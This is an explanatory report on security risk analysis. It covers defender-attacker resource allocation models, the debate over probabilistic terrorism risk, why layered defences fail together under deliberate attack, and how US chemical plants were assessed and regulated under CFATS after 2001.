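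Suppose a disaster would do $100 million of damage at a depot and $80 million at a port. The defender has ten units of money, and each unit cuts the damage by $4 million at the depot or $6 million at the port. A storm is equally likely to hit either site, so the defender wants to minimise the average damage. An attacker will choose the site where the damage would be greater.

| How the defender spends ten units | Damage at depot | Damage at port | Average (storm) | Worst (attacker) |
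| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on the port | 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| In proportion to the possible damage | 78 | 53 | 66 | 78 |
| Eight on the depot, two on the port | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Against storms, the defender should spend all the money on the port, where each unit does more good. Against an attacker, spending it all there would achieve nothing, because the attacker would go to the depot. The defender should instead spend most of the money on the depot, even though each unit does less good there, until the two sites are equally attractive to the attacker. Golany and colleagues point out that the common practice of spending in proportion is not the best answer to either problem, and in this example it comes second in both columns.

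The attacker in this example wants to maximise the defender's loss. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012) make the same assumption in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, which extends the problem to several kinds of defence. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, considers it unrealistic, since an attacker may prefer a famous landmark to a target whose loss would do more damage. In Bier's model, the attacker sees the defences but the defender is unsure which targets the attacker values, so it may make sense to protect more than one.

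### Effort, displacement and deterrence

An attacker can also respond to a stronger defence by trying harder. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model an attacker who chooses how much effort *a* to put into attacking a single target, after seeing the defender's investment *d*. In their worked case the attack succeeds with probability

*a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*)),

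where *c* is the security that the target had to begin with. Effort costs the attacker one unit of value per unit spent. If success is worth *u*, the attacker gains most by setting

*a* = √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*),

or zero if that is negative. With *u* = 500 and *c* = 1, the results are as follows. The last column gives the chance of success that an analyst would predict by assuming that effort stays where it was before the defender spent anything.

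| Defender's investment | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Prediction with fixed effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

The attacker responds to the first 11.5 units of defence by doubling the effort. The defence still cuts the chance of success by about 42%, but the fixed-effort calculation predicted 62%. Beyond that point, extra effort gains the attacker too little, so the attacker reduces effort as the defence grows. At 49 units the attacker gives up, and the defence has done better than the fixed-effort calculation predicted. An attacker who valued the target less (*u* below 40) would never respond to defence by increasing the effort, and one with *u* of 10 or less would not attack even an undefended target. The defender needs some idea of how much the attacker wants the target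 to tell which part of the curve applies.

When there are several targets, an attacker who meets a stronger defence at one can attack another instead. This is called displacement. In Bier's model, the attacker chooses the target with the highest product of value and chance of success, so making one target safer makes an attack on another more likely. A target can therefore be too secure. If the defender can't improve a weakly defended site, wasting the money may be better than spending it on a site that is already very safe. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only the owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. If attackers then switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the country is hardly any safer, even though the owners of the tallest buildings are much safer.

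When neighbouring buildings have separate owners, each owner has a reason to spend too much on protection. Each gains by pushing the attacker towards a neighbour, the neighbour responds, and together they spend more than a single owner of all the buildings would. Bier thinks insurance might limit this overspending, because an insurer bears losses at many buildings and gains little when an attack moves from one to another. Brown and Cox worry that government-backed insurance instead weakens owners' reasons to protect themselves and leaves more easy targets. Which effect is larger depends on whether protective measures stop attacks or mostly move them.

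Deterrence means the attacker doesn't attack at all. Bier represents it with an opportunity cost, which covers whatever the attacker gives up or risks by attacking, including retaliation and the chance to use the same resources elsewhere. If no target is worth that much to the attacker, there is no attack. A defence can therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as shift them to other targets. Raising the opportunity cost also protects every target, which matters when there are too many to guard. With thousands of similar bridges, the chance that an attacker picks any particular one is so small that guarding them individually isn't worth the cost.

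A defender who wants to deter attacks usually has to let the attacker see the defences. Zhuang and Bier show that a defender who moves first and openly will generally do at least as well as one who keeps the investment secret, because the defender could always openly choose the defence that would have been best in secret. This result doesn't extend to publishing the analysis behind the defence, since a ranked list of the weakest fences would help an attacker choose a target. It also assumes that the attacker already understands the target as well as the defender does.

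### In defence of probabilities

Barry Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the approach that Brown and Cox criticise. They call expected loss "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it is the probability of an attack, a flood or a pump failure. Ezell later wrote in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

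Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula gives misleading results in practice. Neither side gives a measured error rate for real defensive decisions.

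The two sides also disagreed about how well experts can forecast. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that found expert forecasts of political events and conflicts slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military programme for predicting crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by citing an evaluation of the programme that found simple models could come close to that target by relying largely on recent events. Such models score well because most countries at peace stay at peace, but a model that only repeats the recent past will miss the start and end of every conflict. This is a good reason to distrust a headline accuracy figure, but it is weaker evidence about how well experts can judge which of several sites an attacker would find easiest.

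Ezell and colleagues warn that game theory describes how a game should be played, which may not be how people play it, and that an analyst can solve the wrong game. Zhuang and Bier assume in their game-theoretic model that each side knows what the other values and how effort and defence affect the odds. They offer the model for qualitative insight and don't expect it to guide specific decisions, because its inputs are so hard to estimate. Bier's model leaves out computer hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge.

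Some evidence suggests that real attackers respond to the difficulty and likely benefits of an attack, even if they don't calculate as the models assume. *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?* (Berrebi and Lakdawalla, 2007) examines attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004. Attackers were more likely to hit places that were easier to reach from their bases and from international borders, and places closer to centres of government. After a long period without an attack, the risk was lower for most localities but higher for national and regional capitals, so it would have been wrong to lower the threat estimate for every quiet place. The study is observational and supports a general tendency more than any particular model.

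Analysts can also partly repair the formula. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, keep an estimate of threat but let it shift as the defender invests in security. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can use a decision tree to model what the attacker might learn. In their two-target example, the defender could estimate the probability that the attacker can research B. Splitting the budget adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do the research and reduces them by 36,000 if the attacker can, so it is better only if that probability is above 62.5%. This analysis is still probabilistic, but the analyst no longer sets a fixed probability of attack before considering the attacker's options.

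### Robust optimisation and its price

Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can usually justify a single figure such as 62.5%, and recommend robust optimisation instead. The defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what they know, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the two-target table, that loss is 342,000 deaths for defending only B and 144,000 for splitting the budget, so the defender splits it.

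Planning for the worst case gives a worse result if that case doesn't apply. Against an attacker who can't do any research, splitting the budget doubles the expected deaths, from 60,000 to 120,000. In the depot and port example, the plan that is best against an attacker does $8 million more damage in an average storm than the plan that is best against storms. If a defender is confident that the attacker is poorly informed, or that the hazard is mostly weather, planning for the worst case would mean accepting greater expected losses to guard against a well-informed attacker who may not exist.

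Robust optimisation also relies on judgement. The defender doesn't have to say how likely each case is, but still has to decide which cases are possible and so belong in the set. If the defender in the two-target example had included only the attacker who can't do research, the method would have recommended defending B alone, as the simple analysis did. If a defender includes every conceivable attack on every conceivable target, the budget may be spread too thinly to protect anything.

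Brown and Cox also recommend prioritising spending on resilience, meaning a system's ability to keep working or recover after damage. This approach depends less on guessing what the attacker will do. For a power grid, they think the important question is whether losing a substation could cause a wide blackout, like the accidental one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. An analyst can study that by working out the most damaging attack within an attacker's means and how the grid's operators would respond, without estimating how likely anyone is to attempt it. Spare capacity that maintains the power supply after such an attack would also help after a storm.

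## Why do independent layers stop being independent under attack?

If someone does attack, the frequency of attacks drops out of the calculation, leaving the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs). If three layers share no parts and each fails once in a hundred demands, multiplying their PFDs gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in a million demands. But an attacker may get through all three in about 300 tries, even if the PFDs are accurate.

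Attackers have four ways to succeed more often than we would expect from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. They can choose an input on which a layer fails, get past the layers one at a time, find something that several layers depend on, or repeat an attempt with little effort.

### Choosing the input

The PFD of software is an average over many inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that a program that fails on a particular input will fail every time the same conditions recur, until someone fixes the fault. A filter that wrongly lets through 1% of inputs therefore has a PFD of 1 against anyone who finds one of those inputs and reuses it.

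Averages also hide the tendency of two layers to miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that two layers both miss the next attack as

*Q*₁ × *Q*₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the layers' average miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing each particular attack. The covariance is high when the attacks that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other.

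Suppose two intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in) catch every ordinary attack, but each misses half the attacks of one rare kind. That kind made up 2% of past attacks, so each detector has missed 1% of the total.

| Calculation | Chance that both detectors miss |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply the two averages | 0.01% |
| Use the past mix of attacks | 0.5% |
| Assume the attacker uses only the rare kind | 25% |

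For any single attack, the two detectors fail independently. Across all attacks they often fail together, because the same rare kind of attack is hard for both, and this makes joint failures fifty times as common as the product of their average failure rates. Engineers could measure that overlap from past attacks and allow for it, as they do with common-cause failures. But attackers control the mix of attacks, and by switching to the rare kind they make joint failures another fifty times as common.

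### One layer at a time

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how many tries an attacker needs under different assumptions. In the simplest case, each try is independent of the others and succeeds only if every layer fails at once. If there are *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, the chance of at least one breach in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

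With three layers and a *p* of 0.01, a thousand tries have a 0.1% chance of producing a breach, and a million tries have a 63% chance. This calculation multiplies probabilities across layers, as LOPA does, and then accounts for repeated tries. A fourth layer would offset a hundredfold increase in the number of tries, so adding layers helps the defender more than repetition helps the attacker.

The result changes if the attacker can keep each gain. Once a layer gives way it stays broken, and the attacker moves on to the next. Each layer costs (1 − *p*)/*p* failed tries on average, so all of them together cost

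*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

For the three layers this is 3 × 99 = 297 failed tries, plus the three that succeed.

| Layers, each with a PFD of 0.01 | Average tries if all must fail at once | Average tries if the attacker keeps each gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

At one try a minute, a million tries take nearly two years and 300 take five hours. The layers are as strong as before and still fail independently, but the attacker's work on each now adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

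A flaw in Wi-Fi routers had the same effect. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes an eight-digit PIN whose design let an attacker learn when the first half was right. Eight digits have 100 million combinations, but an attacker needed at most 11,000 tries, according to the official advisory that The Hacker News (2011) quoted: 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second, whose last digit was a checksum. Many routers also had no proper lock-out after repeated wrong guesses.

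Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, show that working on one layer at a time can be the attacker's best strategy. They studied a motor and controller that communicate over three encrypted channels. To take control, an attacker has to find the keys to two of them. Each wrong key the attacker rules out leaves fewer to try on that channel, so the next guess is most likely to succeed on the channel where the attacker has already ruled out the most keys. On average, finding two keys takes only twice the effort of finding one.

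The second key is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who can't complete a full search. An attacker who can test a tenth of the possible keys has a 10% chance of finding one key but only about a 0.5% chance of finding both. A 20% chance of finding both takes more than three times as much effort as a 20% chance of finding one.

An attacker can beat the layers one at a time only if they can tell when they have beaten one. If the system responds the same way whichever layer stopped the attempt, and nothing else reveals progress, the attacker must beat all the layers at once.

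### What detection restores

The figure of 300 tries also assumes that nobody notices the 297 that fail. Lohn therefore adds a chance that the defender catches the attacker on each try. If that chance is 5%, the probability of failing 297 times without getting caught is 0.95²⁹⁷, or about two in ten million. The attacker's chance of getting through all three layers is then again below one in a million.

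But 297 is only the average number of failed tries. Some attackers get lucky and need far fewer, and these are the ones most likely to escape detection. To allow for them, consider what happens at one layer. On each try the attacker has a 1% chance of breaking it and a 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% chance of failing and getting caught. The attacker therefore gets past the layer before getting caught with probability

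0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.17,

and past all three with probability 0.17³, or about 0.5%. That is some 20,000 times higher than the figure based on the average.

The same correction overturns one of Lohn's examples. It has 15 layers with a *p* of 5%, a 5% chance of detection on each try, and 100,000 attackers. Lohn puts the chance of even one breach below 5%, but allowing for lucky attackers raises it to about 99%. The defender would need 22 layers to bring it below 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion survives, because each layer again divides the attacker's chances by a fixed amount. The amount depends on how many failed tries the defender catches:

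| Share of failed tries caught | Chance of getting past one layer | Chance of getting past three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 5% | 17% | 1 in 210 |
| 20% | 5% | 1 in 9,000 |
| All | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last row is the result from LOPA, which multiplies the layers' PFDs. That result is correct for this attacker only if every failed try ends the attack and the next attacker has to start from the beginning.

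For that to happen, the defender must remove the attacker and then repair every layer the attacker broke. If the defender expels an attacker who has broken two layers but repairs neither, the attacker will face only one layer on returning, with a 17% chance of success instead of 0.5%.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because a defender who overheard them could fix the flaw. This is reasonable for rival criminals but not for one attacker with many accounts. If a defender closes accounts but repairs nothing, such an attacker can expect to lose about 15 accounts over the 297 failed tries and still get in. Lohn's model also leaves out an advantage for defenders, since a repair prompted by one attacker may stop others who had found the same flaw.

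Some attackers make their failed attempts where the defender can't see them. In the motor example, an attacker could record a few encrypted messages and spend years searching for the keys elsewhere, or buy a copy of the control system and study it in a private laboratory. The designers had built the keys into the hardware, so the keys would not change while the system was in service. The first row of the table applies to such an attacker. Attackers can also work slowly enough to avoid triggering alerts, so a detection rate measured on careless attackers overestimates the chance of detecting careful ones.

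Defenders can also use layers to gain time. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes a blockade, where at least one layer has to hold, from a delay strategy, where every layer can be broken but the defender finds the attacker before they get through all of them. If an attacker takes two days to find and break each layer, and the defender takes ten days to find and repair a broken one, the number of broken layers levels off at five. Six layers are then enough against one attacker, but ten attackers would require more than fifty. The calculation also assumes that broken layers stay visible. If the attacker hides each break and the defender still needs ten days on average to notice an intruder, the attacker gets through all six layers unseen about 30% of the time.

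Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests ways to slow an attacker down, such as lock-outs after wrong passwords and human approval for large file transfers, though these reduce productivity somewhat. AI could speed up detection more than it speeds up attacks, but if it also makes attacks more frequent, the number of breaches could still rise.

### What the layers share

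An attacker who finds something that all the layers depend on doesn't need to break them separately. Johnston (2010), in *Layered Security*, gives the example of bribing a guard to turn off a building's power for a moment, which disables every electronic layer at once. An alarm, a camera and a badge reader would then fail together, even though they look like three layers on a diagram.

Security products can also miss the same attacks. In *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, Frei (2013) reports that NSS Labs, which evaluated security products, tested 37 firewalls, intrusion-prevention systems and antivirus products with as many as 1,711 exploits, which are programs or data that take advantage of a software flaw. For 606 pairs of products, Frei compared the share of exploits that both missed with the share predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates, which assumes that they fail independently.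 Multiplication underestimated the shared misses for 91% of the pairs, by a factor of six on average and 87 at worst. Only 19 pairs caught every exploit.

Nine firewalls tested in 2013 missed 4% of exploits on average. If their failures had been independent, no exploit should have got past more than three of them, but eight got past all nine. Those eight were 0.47% of the exploits in the test and more than half of those that an average pair of the firewalls missed. Even if a company installed all nine firewalls in series, the stack would have a PFD of 1 against an attacker who has one of the eight exploits.

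Frei attributes the overlap to most vendors getting their information about threats and vulnerabilities from the same sources, though the tests don't show this directly. Some of the pairs came from a single vendor, which might explain part of the overlap, but the nine firewalls came from eight vendors and had the largest prediction error of any group. The testers also used known exploits and didn't choose them for their ability to beat several products, so an attacker who looked for shared weaknesses would probably find more.

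Adding a second product still helped a good deal. Firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems missed 5.8% of exploits on average when used alone and 0.8% when used in pairs. For antivirus and similar products, the miss rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 45% to 26%.

Layers on one computer can share a more basic dependence on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone who controls the kernel can defeat every layer that relies on it. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* describes how Rahul Kashyap of the security company Bromium adjusted a publicly known attack until it got past seven layers of protection, all of which relied on the kernel. Bromium had its own products to sell, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but the layers would depend on the kernel whatever Bromium's test had found.

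### Why copies fail together

Engineers often protect a computer service against breakdowns by running copies of it on several machines. In a draft textbook, the computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) explains why this works against accidents but fails against attacks. Machines in separate places with only a narrow connection between them tend to break down independently. But an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so the attacker can repeat it. If each of three identical copies has a 1% chance of falling to a new attack, the chance that all three fall is close to 1%, rather than the one in a million it would be if they failed independently.

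An attack can be much easier to repeat than to devise. Devising it may take rare expertise or secret information, but its inventor can then package it so that almost anyone can launch it. Keeping several copies of data also makes the data harder to keep secret, because an attacker needs to break into only one copy to steal it.

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers to show that how much redundancy protects a system depends on the attack. These servers are at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the service continues as long as one of them works. Fires and floods at different sites are nearly independent. Destroying all 13 buildings, or guessing 13 well-chosen passwords, would take about 13 times the effort of one. But if all the servers ran software with the same flaw, an attacker who used it to break into one could break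 into the rest with little extra effort. And if corrupting one server were enough to corrupt the whole service, having 13 would give the attacker more places to try.

Repeating the same attempt against the same target usually achieves nothing. Lohn notes that copies of a computer worm tend either all to succeed against a given target or all to fail, because they all do the same thing. The calculation for 300 tries holds only if the attempts differ from one another, and until recently it took human ingenuity to vary them. Lohn worries that AI could produce varied attempts in very large numbers.

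### False comfort

Layers can also weaken security by making the people who rely on them less careful. Johnston, who tested security systems at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes showing managers a simple attack on one of their layers and a cheap fix. At least two dozen times, including some at nuclear facilities, the manager saw no need to act because there were other layers. A guard who notices a stranger behaving oddly may likewise leave it to someone else. Each layer's PFD then rises because the others exist, so the layers are no longer independent.

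Johnston also thinks managers count layers as backups for each other even when the layers protect against different people. A fence keeps outsiders away from a store of valuable material, while tamper-evident seals inside are meant to reveal theft by staff, who come in through the gate. An analyst who multiplied the fence's PFD by the seals' would credit two layers against an insider who faces only one. The Belfer Center's *Why Security Fails* mentions a failure of layered security in which an 82-year-old nun and other protesters got deep into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. Trespass by protesters was a well-understood threat there, but nobody had adequately looked for the weaknesses that let them in.

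The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards at nuclear facilities could reduce security, partly because each guard may do less, expecting the others to compensate. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

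Direct evidence on whether layers work against attackers is scarce. Johnson and Benzinger (2000), in *Layering Boundary Protections*, describe an experiment for a US military research programme in which layers had a cumulative effect against outside attacks. They call the support limited and add that attackers could often go around the layers. Johnston accepts that layers can buy time while a defender studies a new problem, and that seeing many layers may discourage an attacker even if some are weak.

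### Diversity and its limits

The usual remedy for shared weaknesses is diversity, which means deliberately building or choosing layers that differ. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three degrees. With separation, designers keep the layers apart, for example by using separate power supplies or programming teams. With forced diversity, they also require different methods, so a problem that is hard for one team is less likely to cause the same mistake in another. With tailored diversity, they choose each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

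Keeping layers apart doesn't make their failures independent, because they still face the same attacks. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that similar components fail together more often than independence predicts when varying conditions affect them in the same way. Forced diversity can, in theory, make them fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would never fail together if they always missed different ones.

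A defender choosing a second layer should therefore consider which attacks each product misses, as well as how many. Each detector in the earlier example misses half the attacks of the rare kind and nothing else. Suppose a new detector misses 4% of ordinary attacks and 10% of the rare kind, so that on its own it misses about four times as many attacks overall. Together, the new detector and one of the originals miss only 5% of the rare kind, compared with 25% for the original pair. To make this comparison, the defender needs miss rates for each kind of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini found that testers often published only averages. Because an attacker can choose the kind of attack, the pair's miss rate on its worst kind matters more than its average. That rate can be measured only for the kinds of attack that someone has thought to test.

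Diversity also takes money and attention. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know each less well. Two systems also provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato grown in South America. And if an attacker needs to break into only one machine, a mixed network lets them pick the weakest type.

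Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, consider it sensible to run one system everywhere and vary the copies automatically. Other researchers have proposed compiling each copy of a program with random variations, so that an attack relying on the internal details of one copy fails on another. This lets an organisation concentrate its expertise on one system, but every copy would still contain any mistake in the program's logic.

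Diversity does little against an attacker who breaks layers one at a time, since that works even on layers that fail independently.

Diversity can also make secrets easier to steal. Gashi and colleagues consider a designer who can buy encryption for the motor's three channels from five suppliers. One supplier's product has a fatal flaw that only the attacker knows about. If the designer uses one supplier for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that its product is the flawed one, which would let the attacker read messages and forge commands. With three suppliers, the attacker can never forge commands, because that takes two broken channels, but the chance that the attacker can read at least one channel rises to 60%. The designer should therefore use three suppliers only if a forged command would do more than twice as much harm as a leaked message, as it usually would when the motor drives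 dangerous machinery.

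## How were chemical plants assessed for deliberate attack after 2001?

Before September 2001, hazard studies of chemical plants considered accidents, such as an operator opening the wrong valve, but not the possibility that someone might open it to kill people. Plant security was voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2014), although some members of Congress were already worried about it. On 11 September, hijackers used airliners full of fuel as weapons, and an attacker could use a tank of toxic gas near a city in the same way.

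Several states began to regulate security at chemical plants, and companies took their own steps. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2003 that federal agencies had not comprehensively assessed how vulnerable the industry was to terrorism. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to regulate security at high-risk plants.

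### How a security vulnerability assessment works

A security vulnerability assessment (SVA) is a structured study of who might attack a site, how, and with what consequences. CCPS, the publisher of the LOPA textbook, issued guidelines for SVAs soon after the 2001 attacks. The American Petroleum Institute (API) developed a similar method, which became its Standard 780 in 2013. The two methods use different terms but follow much the same steps.

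Suppose a plant has a large chlorine tank near a housing estate and a store of drums holding a chemical that bomb-makers want. The team first lists the critical assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to destroy, steal or misuse. The list includes the tank and the drums, as well as the power supply if losing it would disable the alarms. For each asset, the team notes the harm its loss could cause and the protection already in place.

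The team then describes the possible adversaries and their aims, skills and access. The US rules require a site to consider insiders, outsiders, and outsiders with inside help. Under Standard 780, the team also rates how attractive each asset is to each adversary. Terrorists who want to kill many people at once would prefer the tank, while someone building a bomb would prefer the drums.

The team then writes attack scenarios, each pairing an adversary with an asset and describing how the attack would go. CCPS also lets the team skip the scenarios and decide how well to protect each asset based only on its importance. This is quicker and doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's route, but it can miss weaknesses that only a detailed scenario would reveal.

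For each scenario, the team rates the vulnerability, given the present protection, and the consequence. With ratings from 1 to 5, the results might look like this:

| Scenario | Present protection | Vulnerability | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders break in and release the chlorine | Fence, one guard at night | 3 | 5 |
| A false customer collects an order of drums | Clerk checks the paperwork | 4 | 4 |
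| An employee steals one drum a week | Stock count once a year | 5 | 4 |

Finally, the team proposes countermeasures and rates the scenarios again. The dishonest employee could take about 50 drums before the yearly count. With a weekly count, the plant would notice after the first or second drum, so this cheap change would greatly reduce the vulnerability. The tank is harder to deal with. More guards would lower the vulnerability, and a smaller tank would lower the consequence.

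### Where it departs from a process hazard analysis

In a process hazard analysis, the team follows the pipework and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from its design value. Theft never comes up, because stealing a chemical doesn't disturb the process and the harm happens elsewhere. Yet theft was the reason for regulating about 90% of the sites that DHS had ranked by 2013.

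Hazard teams also usually ignore scenarios that need two unrelated failures at once, which is reasonable for accidents. If two faults each occur once in ten years and last a day, they will overlap about once in 18,000 years. An attacker can cause both at the same time, so an SVA team has to include these scenarios.

In a security vulnerability assessment (SVA), analysts treat the protection layers credited in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as possible targets. An automatic shutdown protects the plant only if an attacker can't disable it first, either by hand or through the control system.

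LOPA starts from a yearly frequency based on failure records. No plant has a useful record of attacks on itself, so an SVA team rates the threat by judgement. A threat rated 4 is not twice as likely as one rated 2, and multiplying such ratings has the same problems as the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula.

An SVA also has to stay secret, since it amounts to a list of the plant's weak points. DHS exempted these documents from freedom-of-information requests, and anyone who disclosed one could face a fine. But firefighters need to know what chemicals a plant holds. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), auditors interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites, and found that 13 had no access to the DHS system that held the data on those sites.

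### The federal programme

DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The standards listed 322 "chemicals of interest" and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site that had at least that much of a chemical had to fill in an online survey. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which burns if it escapes, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which someone might steal to use as a weapon. DHS considered three dangers: release of the chemical at the site, theft, and sabotage, by which it meant taking a chemical away and mixing it with water to produce a toxic gas.

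About 40,000 sites reported to DHS, which judged roughly a tenth of them to be high-risk and sorted these into four tiers. By January 2013 it had placed 117 sites in tier 1, the most dangerous, and 1,932 in tier 4. Each high-risk site had to submit a security vulnerability assessment (SVA) and then a security plan that met 18 performance standards, which covered areas such as the perimeter, access control, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A performance standard sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require a secure perimeter without specifying the height of the fence. Sites in higher tiers had to meet stricter versions of the standards.

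DHS inspectors visited before approving a plan and returned later to check that the site was following it. DHS could fine a site that didn't comply and eventually shut it down. The program started slowly, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue. DHS then sped up, and by May 2018 it had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections.

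The programme had two large gaps. Congress had exempted water and wastewater works, military sites, and sites already regulated under nuclear or maritime security laws. An attacker deterred by a well-guarded chemical plant could therefore look for the same chemical at a less protected exempt site. DHS also relied on companies to report themselves. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, where an explosion killed 15 people in April 2013, had never reported to DHS, although it apparently held more than the threshold quantity for reporting.

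### How DHS calculated the tiers

DHS was supposed to base each site's tier on threat, vulnerability and consequence. In 2013 GAO found that it was mostly using consequence, and was counting deaths and injuries but not economic damage. For the 90% of ranked sites where the danger was theft, DHS ignored threat. For the rest, it used five-year-old threat data. It treated every site as equally vulnerable, so a plant with armed guards would be in the same tier as one with a broken fence if both held the same chemicals in similar places.

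DHS had reasons for some of this. Companies tended to overstate or understate their own vulnerability, and nobody could predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO was also judging the tiers against a formula whose inputs are doubtful when the attacker can choose how to act. Ranking sites by the harm an attack could do is a defensible way to set priorities, as long as the estimates of harm are right.

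Many of the assessments were wrong. In 2011 DHS learned that it had been using incorrect data on toxic releases. It moved about 250 sites to a lower tier and later dropped about 100 of those from the programme. In 2012 it found that its model left out population density for some 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. GAO (2015) then reported that DHS had never checked a key figure that companies calculated themselves, the distance at which a toxic gas cloud could still cause serious injury. From a random sample of 475 sites, GAO estimated that about 4,200 of nearly 37,000 sites had this distance wrong, with a margin of error that put the number between 2,800 and 5,800.

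In 2016, DHS began to calculate the affected area itself, and its staff started checking the surveys by hand. It also added economic damage to the model and revised how it scored threat and vulnerability. By February 2018 it had applied the new method to 29,195 sites, including 2,367 that were new to the programme, and found 3,500 to be high-risk. After eleven years, DHS could count plans and visits, but according to GAO it still didn't measure how much inspections reduced a site's vulnerability.

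### Leaving the programme

Under the original method, a company could lower its tier or leave the programme by keeping less of the chemical, but not by hiring guards, because DHS gave no credit for them.

Many companies seem to have done so. The Department of Homeland Security (2012) told Congress that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their chemicals of interest since the programme began, and that more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. By August 2013, more than 3,000 sites had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings, according to the department's *Statement for the Record* (2013).

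DHS produced these figures itself and presented them while asking Congress to continue the programme. Some sites would have changed their stocks anyway, since companies close plants and drop products for ordinary business reasons. DHS also didn't say where the chemicals went. Its totals would count a company as a success even if it had moved its stock to a warehouse elsewhere or taken smaller deliveries more often. The figures are consistent with regulation leading companies to hold less, but they don't show how much the danger to the public fell.

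### Removing the target

Inherently safer technology reduces the hazard itself by using a less dangerous chemical, keeping less of it, or running the process at lower pressure and temperature. For example, a plant that no longer holds chlorine doesn't have to guard it. The idea comes from accident prevention, where the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed it up in the 1970s as "what you don't have, can't leak".

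Congress argued for years over whether the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) should be able to require chemical plants to use safer processes. Under the 2006 law, DHS could reject a security plan for failing to meet a standard but not for lacking a particular measure, so it couldn't order a company to change its process. In 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let DHS require safer processes at some of the highest-risk sites, but it never became law.

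The case for a requirement is strong where the danger is a release. An attacker who studies a plant's guards, fences and alarms can defeat them all together, but can't release gas from an empty tank. The benefit doesn't depend on estimating how likely an attack is, and it extends to accidents. Supporters add that a company has too little reason to make the change unprompted because it doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster in the surrounding town.

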